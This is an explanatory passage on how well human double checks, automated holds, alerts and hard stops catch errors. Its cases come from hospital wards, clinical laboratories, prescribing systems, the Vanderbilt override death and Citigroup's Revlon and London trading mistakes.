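*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on a researcher's 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in England. Most medicines officially needed an independent second check, but nurses completed very few. One nurse explained that a colleague shows you the bottle, says it is paracetamol and that she wants 3 ml, and you just say yes or no. Such primed checking had developed as a way to get the required signatures from two registered nurses without enough people or time, and the researchers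 call the process "performative at best".

The nurses had understandable reasons. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in her last three shifts, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She would usually be correct, but if Wednesday's dose was wrong, nurses who reasoned this way would repeat the error every day. In one hospital, a computer on a trolley took up one person's space in the small medicines room, so two nurses could hardly work there together. Some of the rules also seemed arbitrary. A nurse could give an inhaler alone, but needed a colleague if she attached a yellow spacer to it. Yet one children's service declined to drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines when its hospital's safety officers asked whether it wanted to.

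A hospital that tries to improve double checking by counting signatures may get more signatures without better checks. In an American rehabilitation facility that Zhao and colleagues describe, staff training and stickers for the second nurse to sign raised the share of insulin doses with a documented double check from 35% to 72%. Nobody knows how many of those checks were independent. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, observers covertly watched nurses before and after a retraining programme. The share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because no second nurse was free or nurses did not want to interrupt a busy colleague.

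An American children's hospital had more success with checks of the pumps that deliver drugs during scans. It built the check into a pause that staff already took before each procedure, and gave them regular feedback. Checks rose from 0% to 90% of cases, and staff corrected four programming errors before the drug reached a patient. These corrections are much better evidence of the check's value than a count of signatures, though the hospital had no comparison group.

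Planted errors show more directly what happens during a check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) describes a training exercise in which 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepared morphine for a mannequin. The room contained four errors, including an expired bottle and a wristband that did not match the patient's record. Between 55% and 63% of pairs found each error. The typical pair completed only one of the seven steps of a proper double check, and only 29% looked at the original prescription and the drug. Nobody did the exercise alone, so it doesn't show how much the second person added.

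Nurses may miss an error even when they double-check the step where it occurred. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong without noticing the error.

### Sharing the job of watching a machine

In psychology, social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Reviewers of automated decisions may do this when they know a colleague is also checking, or when they think of the machine as a colleague who has already checked.

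In another of the simulated flight experiments for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

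On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If a lone student missed 1.85 events, two equally good students working independently should have missed only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected an improvement that large. The test was demanding because the co-pilots had other work and had to speak up when they noticed something, but a second reviewer in an office often has other work too.

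Students who were taught about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display.

Skitka did not measure how often each person checked the instruments, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the pairs were loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking among 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

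| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| Two such people combined | 125 |

The pairs did not check significantly more diagnoses than one person working alone, mainly because each partner checked fewer, rather than because partners happened to check the same ones. Two people who each independently check 85 of 144 diagnoses would cover about 120 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. If both partners had checked as many as people working alone, they would have covered about 137.

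The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures, and people who shared the task found 25% fewer of them than people working alone. Even the combined pairs did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs had an advantage. This fits Skitka's earlier finding that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Two nurses who sign for the same dose are both identifiable, but neither has to answer for her own checking if the hospital only asks whether the dose was right.

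### Does seeing the first answer matter?

In those experiments, both people checked at the same time, but on a ward the second nurse usually checks after the first, as a second caseworker would in an office. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement by asking people to find a rare letter hidden in mammogram-like images.

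In the first experiment, no one saw anyone else's answers. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Those who believed they were one of two inspectors worked just as hard, and when Cymek combined their results in pairs, the pairs found 71%. Two people who each find 40% independently should together find about 64%, so a second independent check can help as much in practice as probability predicts. The pairs also averaged 3.0 false alarms over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

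In the second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session, then stopped appearing although targets remained. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. The combined pairs again did much better than one person, finding 67%.

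A second check can therefore be worth having even when the checker has seen the first answer. But Cymek's inspectors had nothing else to do, whereas a ward nurse often has to leave her own patients to check a colleague's syringe. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people inspected chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a reliable colleague's results did much less checking of their own, while those who could not see the results did no less than people working alone. Pairs still caught more defects than individuals in both cases. Sharing the first answer therefore seems to do more harm when the second checker is busy, though nobody has compared the same task with and without other work.

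The first inspector can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but it missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

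The students who followed the robot had searched just as much of each board and taken just as long. They also said they made an effort and felt responsible. The researchers suspect these students were looking without paying full attention. If so, an organisation could not detect the problem from records of which documents a reviewer opened or how long she spent on them. The experiment was small, and all five misses came after a long run of perfect marks, so the exact loss may not apply elsewhere.

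Students still did far better with the robot than alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if students accepted its marks, fewer than two defects were left on average. Students working alone missed about 19. The loss of attention matters more if the organisation relies on the person to catch what the machine missed, because the catch rate for those defects fell from 85% to 66%.

### What makes a second check independent

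Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse calculate the dose from the original order and record her result separately before looking at the first nurse's work. Complete independence is difficult on a ward because the syringe shows how much the first nurse thinks the child should get. The second nurse can reduce this influence by calculating the dose before she looks at the syringe.

At the benefit agency, a second caseworker would open the payroll record herself instead of relying on the first caseworker's notes or the summary line. Her screen would hide the software's answer and her colleague's until she had entered "pay" or "refuse". Where possible, the two caseworkers should also use different evidence, such as the employer's record and the claimant's payslip, so that one misleading document cannot affect both decisions.

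The case for independent checks on wards still rests more on this reasoning and on laboratory experiments than on results from patients. According to Zhao and colleagues, none of the studies Koyama and colleagues reviewed compared error rates after independent checks with those after primed checks.

Independent checks also take longer, so a hospital could not do them for every dose with the same staff. It might still stop more errors by checking fewer doses independently. Suppose an independent check takes twice as long as a primed one, so the same hours cover half as many doses. With the catch rates from the first example, primed checks on every dose would stop 4 more errors out of every 100, while independent checks on a random half would stop 12. Checking the riskiest half instead of a random half should stop more.

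Recording the two checks separately would also let the hospital count the errors that only the second nurse caught and judge whether her check is worth the time. A low count, like a high approval rate, could mean either that there were few errors to catch or that the reviewer missed them. To find out which, the hospital would also need to plant a few errors after the first check, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient.

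## Hospital laboratories and prescribing systems that hold items for release

Hospitals use software holds for blood test results, prescriptions and the drugs in ward cabinets. These holds are harder to skip than a double check, which a nurse can skip when no colleague is free because she already has the drug in her hand. Holds stop some errors, but they also delay correct items, and the delay can harm patients.

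### How a laboratory chooses which results to hold

Laboratories have to check results for mistakes before doctors act on them, and many leave most of this work to autoverification software. The software tests each result against fixed rules, sends those that pass straight to the patient's record, and holds the rest for a technologist.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe the rules at a large hospital in Beijing. A full thyroid profile there measures TSH, the hormone that prompts the thyroid to work, and the thyroid's own hormones in four ways, one of which is called free T4. The software applies five kinds of rule:

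1. **Quality control.** The laboratory regularly measures control samples with known values. If these come out wrong, the software holds patients' results as well.
2. **Instrument flags.** The analyser reports problems such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood.
3. **Delta check.** The software compares the result with the patient's previous one, if that is no more than 60 days old, and holds it if the change is too large.
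4. **Limits.** The software holds results outside the range that covered 99% of the laboratory's past results.
5. **Consistency.** The software holds combinations that make little biological sense, such as low TSH with low thyroid hormones. Normally TSH rises when thyroid hormones fall.

Suppose a woman takes tablets for an underactive thyroid. Forty days ago her TSH was 2.0 and her free T4 was 1.30. Today her TSH is 3.5 and her free T4 is 1.20. Her other hormones are normal and have barely changed.

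| Check | Today's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Control samples gave the expected values | Pass |
| Instrument flags | None | Pass |
| Delta check | Free T4 fell by 8% (threshold 28.8%), TSH rose by 75% (threshold 62.0%) | Hold |
| Limits | TSH is between 0.151 and 8.456, free T4 between 0.80 and 1.81 | Would pass |
| Consistency | All hormones are normal | Would pass |

The threshold for TSH comes from how much the result would vary even if nothing had happened to the patient:

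**1.96 × √2 × √(7.1² + 21.2²) ≈ 62%**

Here 7.1% is the variation of the laboratory's measurements and 21.2% is the natural variation within one person. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. The factor 1.96 sets the threshold so that a stable patient crosses it by chance about one time in 20.

The software therefore holds this woman's results although all of them are normal. A technologist can check the label, rerun the sample and find out whether her doctor has changed the dose. If someone had put another patient's blood in her tube, only the delta check, of the five rules, would have flagged the results. It would not have flagged them if the other patient's TSH had been 3.0, a rise of only 50%, and it cannot be applied to a patient who has no recent result.

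A named person releases each held result, but nobody signs the results that pass the rules. Only the laboratory staff who wrote and tested the rules can answer for those results, so they are accountable for the system rather than for each result.

### Pass rates and missed errors

Over three months in 2022, the Beijing system processed 57,488 specimens and released the results for 43,224 of them, or 75.2%, without human review. The laboratory then loosened some limits that had held too many harmless results, and the share rose to 77.8%. The median time from receiving a specimen to reporting its result fell from 122 minutes to 89.

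Other laboratories report similar rates, though the rate depends on whether they count individual results or whole tubes. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026), a Turkish hospital's software released 71% of results but only 21% of tubes, because one held result keeps a tube's report incomplete. The software saved a median of only 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones.

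A pass rate measures how much work the software saves. A laboratory could reach 100% by switching the rules off, so the rate is a poor basis for choosing between sets of rules. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, compared four sets of rules for a diabetes test, with pass rates from about 79% to 84%. They preferred the set with the highest pass rate, partly because of that rate, but did not report how many faulty results each set would have released.

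There is little evidence on how often the thyroid system misses errors. During a five-day trial before launch, the software passed 4,540 results. Two senior technologists re-examined 151 of these and found none that it should have held. With a sample that small, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 2%, or about 860 of the 43,224 specimens released later.

The check of 151 results can reveal little about whether the software catches sample mix-ups. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* estimates that about one sample in 1,000 contains the wrong patient's blood, and notes that the true rate is probably higher. At the estimated rate, there is an 86% chance that 151 samples contain no mix-ups, so the check would probably have found none even if the software missed every one. The sampling that Gao, Ma and colleagues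 report from after the launch covered results that the software had held, which can reveal unnecessary holds but not missed errors.

*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reports a much better test at another Chinese hospital. For two months the software evaluated blood-clotting tests without releasing any results, while a technologist and a specialist checked every routine case as before. In the first month the reviewers held 863 of 13,949 samples. The software would have released five of those, all of which appeared to contain small clots that the analyser had not detected. The researchers added a rule for the pattern these samples shared. In the second month, the software held all 892 samples that the reviewers held.

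Checking everything for two months took a lot of work, but it found a fault that a sample of 151 would almost certainly have missed.

### What looser rules let through

A laboratory that saves more work through automatic release will also release more results that a careful person would have questioned. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*. Experts from 20 Chinese hospitals judged 20,996 reports, and the researchers ran an older and a newer set of rules on the same reports.

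| | Older rules | Newer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released automatically | 10,394 (49.5%) | 15,511 (73.9%) |
| Experts would have held, software held | 1,605 | 1,366 |
| Experts would have held, software released | 203 | 442 |
| Experts would have released, software held | 8,997 | 4,119 |

Zhu and colleagues call the new system's effectiveness comparable, which is generous. The newer rules agreed with the experts far more often overall, but they released more than twice as many reports that the experts wanted to hold. Technologists would see only 76% of all the reports that the experts wanted to hold. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the newer rules spared technologists nearly 4,900 unnecessary reviews and a report that an expert would hold is not necessarily wrong.

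Experts also disagree about what to hold. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022), seven reviewers at a Turkish hospital judged the same 328 reports. Of the 255 that the software had passed, one reviewer would have held six and another 45. A laboratory that validated its rules against the first reviewer would conclude that they missed very little, but it would probably rewrite them if it used the second.

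### How many errors technologists catch

There is much less research on how often technologists themselves catch errors, and most of it uses simulated mix-ups. In *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), laboratory staff compared current and previous results for salts and kidney function and judged whether both sets came from the same patient. They were right 77.8% of the time, while the eight computer models tested were right between 86.5% and 92.1% of the time.

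A second experiment, *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence* (2021), gave staff an AI model's prediction as well as the results and let them make the final decision:

| | Staff supervising the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mix-ups caught | 73.7% | 90.6% |
| Correct samples wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 5.5% |

Human supervision made the model worse on both counts and let through nearly three times as many mix-ups. This is strong evidence against having a person confirm each prediction by looking at the same numbers. It applies less to technologists at work, who can get new information by inspecting the tube, running the sample again or calling the ward.

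The experiment also swapped half of the samples, which made mix-ups far more common than they are in practice. If one in 1,000 were swapped, the AI alone would catch about 91 of the 100 mix-ups among 100,000 samples but also flag about 5,500 correct samples. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a study that simulated realistic mix-up rates using blood counts. Depending on the threshold, between 1% and 67% of the flagged samples were real mix-ups. When only 1% of flags are real, the prevalence effect could lead technologists to dismiss real mix-ups along with the false alarms.

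Time pressure may cause reviewers to catch even fewer errors. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) describes a study in which specialists validated 3,829 samples in real time while a neural network judged the same samples. Specialists then re-examined the disagreements without time pressure and found that 127 accepted results were invalid and nine rejected results were valid. The re-examination excluded results on which the specialists and the network had agreed, so it could not reveal errors that both had missed.

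### Soft warnings and hard stops in prescribing

Laboratory software can hold a result without anyone's approval, whereas prescribing software acts on an order that a doctor has already decided to place. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes three kinds of stop for these orders. A soft stop shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it.

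Doctors override most soft warnings. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, report that 49% to 96% of alerts are overridden. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) also reports that override rates can exceed 90%.

Many of these overrides are probably right. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. From 2020 to 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Calculated from the paper's counts, the override rate was 60% for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before and 4% for the others. A doctor who knows that her patient has taken the drug without trouble has information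 that the alert does not include, though she may be underestimating a risk that builds up over time.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors dismiss many of them. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, and 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of the studies failed basic tests of quality. Only 11 reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit.

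An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses all three degrees of force. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
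| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The pattern is unsurprising, but how forcefully the software intervened does not fully explain the differences. The level of intervention depended on the kind of problem, and a hospital would sensibly reserve mandatory blocks for the clearest mistakes. Tang and colleagues also count any prescription the doctor did not issue as a success, whether or not the software was right to object.

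The wording of a rule can matter as much as its force. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dose rule for a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors withdrew or changed about 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged that year. If the new rule is correct, thousands of wrong doses had probably gone through each month before the revision, without any warning for doctors to dismiss.

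### The hard stop that researchers had to switch off

The best-known experiment on hard stops concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients taking warfarin much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a year after they and their colleagues published it. Beginning in August 2006, they randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to a nearly hard stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned about the risk.

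If a clinician in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. The clinician could still get the drug for the patient by telephoning the pharmacy, or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the on-screen option for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group. In the second group, the computer showed no alerts but recorded 148 orders that would have triggered one, and 13.5% of those had the desired outcome. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure must refer to the odds, because the reorder rate was about half as high with the hard stop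 (43% compared with 86.5%). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although a difference remained at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed:

- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
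- Two patients got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

None of them appears to have suffered an infection or a clot as a result. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical for the opposite reason. It was so sure the hard stop would work that it thought nobody should go without it.

The main measure of success could not have revealed the delays, because it counted both a clinician who abandoned a dangerous order and one who gave up on a necessary drug as "not reordering within ten minutes". The researchers found the delays only because they looked for them separately every month. An organisation that judges a hold by how many items it stops will miss such delays too.

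The trial does not show whether the hard stop did more good than harm, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. The alerts in the hard-stop group involved 52 patients. If the difference between the groups was the same for patients as for alerts, the block kept about 23 of them off the combination. If one in 20 of those 23 would otherwise have had a serious bleed, the hard stop prevented about one bleed and interrupted four treatments. The one in 20 is an invented figure, and if the risk were much higher, the block would seem well worth the interruptions. Stopping the trial was reasonable for a board that could see the delays and not the prevented bleeds, but that decision does not show that hard stops are generally harmful.

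Later research supports using hard-stop alerts sparingly. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of alerts that either block an action or require a third party to override them. TechTarget reports that clinicians in one of the studies accepted the alerts well, probably because they were rare. Powers and colleagues recommend involving users in the design and looking carefully for harm. A later review by Bell and colleagues still lists the Philadelphia trial as the only study that found unintended consequences of this kind, though few of the studies looked at patients' outcomes.

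The delays suggest that any hold should include a plan for the correct items it will catch. Laboratories have such a plan for results so extreme that the patient may be in immediate danger. At Wang and colleagues' hospital, the software holds these results, but a specialist checks them at once, repeats the test and has someone telephone the doctor, so the hold moves the most urgent results to the front of the queue. In Philadelphia, by contrast, a clinician had to make the phone call herself, and if she didn't, the order stayed blocked.

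### When a pharmacist has to release the drug

Many hospitals also have a pharmacist check each order before a nurse can get the drug. The pharmacist compares the doctor's order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and condition. If she approves it, the drug is listed under the patient's name in the ward's dispensing cabinet, a set of computer-controlled locked drawers. This is a hold with named release, and unlike a second nurse at the bedside, the pharmacist can check the order before anyone has prepared a dose.

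The Shanghai hospital has a weaker hold for prescriptions at the warning level. If a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription and a pharmacist is online, the prescription goes to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issues it. Of the 1,384 prescriptions that went to a pharmacist in 2024, 295 reached this time limit. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 others. Doctors could reject a disapproval by giving a reason, which they did 60 times, and they issued 58 of those prescriptions.

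The time limit makes sense in a clinic that issues more than two million prescriptions a year, where even a short wait soon produces a queue. But if a prescription is released because the pharmacist didn't respond in time, no pharmacist is responsible for it, and the record cannot show whether she looked at it, was busy with another or had left her desk. If the hospital doesn't have enough pharmacists to hold every such prescription until one reviews it, it could hold only the most dangerous ones and release the others without recording them as reviewed.

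### The override at Vanderbilt

A hospital cannot require a pharmacist's approval before every dose, because a patient who has stopped breathing may need a drug within seconds. Dispensing cabinets therefore have an override that lets a nurse take certain drugs before a pharmacist approves them.

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed Versed, a sedative, to calm Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, before a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a dispensing cabinet and did not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it, and Murphey died the next day.

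No doctor had ordered vecuronium for Murphey, so no pharmacist had approved it, and it would not have appeared under her name through the ordinary route. The override removed that protection and left the only remaining check to the person who wanted the drug, who was sure at the time that she knew what it was.

The cabinet recorded the nurse, the drug and the time, so accountability for the item was nearly complete. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

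Vaught could have saved Murphey's life by reading the label. The vial's cap warned that it contained a paralysing agent, and she had to mix the powder with liquid, which Versed does not require. But Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt were using overrides every day at the time, even to get bags of fluid, because of problems with the hospital's new computer system. If so, the override had become an ordinary way to get drugs rather than an emergency measure, and its warnings had become as familiar as the prompts that developers approve without reading.

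The conviction may make nurses more careful, but it could also make errors harder to find, because hospitals learn about many drug errors only from the people who made them. Vaught had reported her own mistake, and nursing organisations warned that others would hesitate to do the same.

Better cabinet design would depend less on a nurse's attention. If the cabinet had required five letters, typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. A hospital can also keep paralysing drugs off the general override list and store them in sealed emergency kits. It can have a pharmacist review every override immediately afterwards, which delays nothing and might catch a wrong drug before the nurse gives it. It can also count overrides by drug and ward. A sudden rise in overrides for bags of fluid would show that the ordinary route had stopped working, before anyone used the override for something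 dangerous.

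## Citigroup's payment approvals, dismissed warnings and missing block

Banks usually won't release a large payment until at least two people have approved it. Under this system, known as maker-checker approval, a "maker" enters the payment and a "checker" reviews it. Some banks add an "approver", who has the final say. This is a hold with named release, because the payment stays inside the bank until everyone has signed off. Two of the best-known mistakes at Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, got through this kind of approval. A third got past a London trader who was working alone, with software that displayed hundreds of warnings.

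### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon took out a $1.8 billion loan due in September 2023. Citibank, part of Citigroup, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the outstanding principal, about $894 million, from its own money.

In a 2021 judgment after a trial, Judge Jesse Furman established how this happened. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated his account almost word for word in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022).

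Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one that day. In Flexcube, the bank's payment software, the easiest way to process the exchange was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The lenders would get their interest, while the principal would stay inside the bank in a "wash account". Staff would then set up the loan again for the lenders who remained.

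Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default because most of its payments went to outsiders. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each. Citibank's manual contained these instructions.

The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, worked in India for the contractor Wipro. He ticked only PRINCIPAL, then emailed the checker, Arokia Raj, to say that the principal was going to the wash account. Raj, who also worked for Wipro, reviewed the entry and agreed. He emailed the same message to the approver, Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, who approved the entry.

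Raj still had one chance to stop the payment. Furman found that as Raj completed the transaction, his screen showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to continue. The warning didn't give the amount. Raj expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Managers controlling about half of the money soon agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but the appeals court overturned his judgment in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

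### When everyone has the same wrong belief

All three men believed ticking PRINCIPAL was enough. Their checks were also primed, like most of the nurses' double checks, because each email told the next person what he should find.

Independent checks would probably not have helped. If Fratta had entered the transaction himself without seeing Ravi's version, he would presumably have ticked the same single box.

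An extra checker is useful against slips such as a mistyped digit, because two people seldom make the same slip on the same payment. She is no use against a misunderstanding that she shares with the rest of the team. Suppose 5% of faulty payments come from a belief that everyone on the team holds, and each checker independently catches 90% of the others. The share of errors that gets through is:

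**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ, where n is the number of checkers**

One checker lets through 14.5% of the errors and two let through about 6%. Ten checkers would still let through 5%.

A bank could try to choose an approver who learned the software elsewhere, or require everyone to follow the manual line by line. In a separate opinion on the appeal, Judge Park (2022) calls the boxes "cryptically named", so clearer labels might also have helped.

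But Citibank could have caught this error without anyone understanding the boxes. Revlon had sent it only enough money for the interest. The statements Citibank prepared for the lenders also showed only interest, and Park notes that the amounts it wired were more than 100 times larger. A simple rule could have held any payment that didn't match its statement. Even showing the amount in Raj's warning would have given him a good reason to stop, since he expected to send $7.8 million, not $900 million.

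### How $58 million became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader was able to see the amount of the order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains what went wrong.

The order screen had one field for the dollar value of the shares and another for the quantity, the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a $444 billion order, made up of separate orders for 349 stocks.

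The trader then checked the order's value in a field that normally multiplied the quantity by the price of the index. The software wasn't receiving the price that morning and used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
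|---|---|---|
| Order the trader meant to place | | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard stops on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

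Automatic controls therefore kept most of the order off the market, but the bank still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The loss could have been much larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that splits an order into small pieces and sells them over the day. Only a small part of the order had been sold when the trader cancelled it 14 minutes later. The algorithm was meant to get a fair average price, but selling gradually also left time for someone to notice the mistake.

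### 711 warnings and one button

Before any shares went on sale, the order software opened a box containing 711 warnings. The box showed 18 lines at a time, and reading them all at two seconds per line would have taken about 24 minutes.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. Its *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard stops and the other 646 were soft warnings. The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down, dismissing all 646 soft warnings with a single click.

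Perhaps the most relevant warning was at the very bottom. The order exceeded the bank's soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole order. But because the price was missing, the warning displayed a message that the value could not be found instead of the value itself. The same fault affected both the field that the trader relied on and the warning that might have corrected it, much as one false belief undermined three people's checks of the Revlon payment.

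The number of warnings was a clue that the order was wrong. Most were for individual orders worth more than $50 million or exceeding 30% of a stock's normal daily trading. The intended $58 million order, spread over 349 stocks, averaged about $166,000 per stock, so it should have triggered almost none of them.

Neither regulator explains why the trader wasn't alarmed, but it may be partly because such warnings were familiar. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a price-limit warning that turned out to be important. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The market data was faulty again in May 2022, so a long list of warnings may have looked routine.

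In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors had already reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders were overriding soft warnings appropriately, including in the software used for this trade.

A better box would have put the value of the whole order at the top, grouped the repeated warnings and shown the hard stops separately, but even that might not have been enough. After dismissing the warnings, the trader got a second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The figure was correct and visible without scrolling, but the trader clicked "OK". The trader had already checked the amount once and probably regarded the box as a formality. The Revlon warning might have worked better with an amount in it, but this trader's response is a reason not to count on that.

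### The block that New York already had

The order software had hard stops for individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none for the value of the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a stop since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the bank never introduced it in London.

The FCA concludes that this hard stop would have cancelled the entire order. It would presumably have done so even with the price missing, if it worked the same way as the soft warning, which still appeared although it couldn't show a value.

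Another hard stop in London rejected orders above 95% of a stock's normal daily trading, but only if they went straight to an exchange. It did not cover this trade, which went through the bank's algorithms. According to the FCA, it too would have blocked everything if it had applied.

A third control was too loose. The algorithm suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its starting price. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, this control suspended only eight orders.

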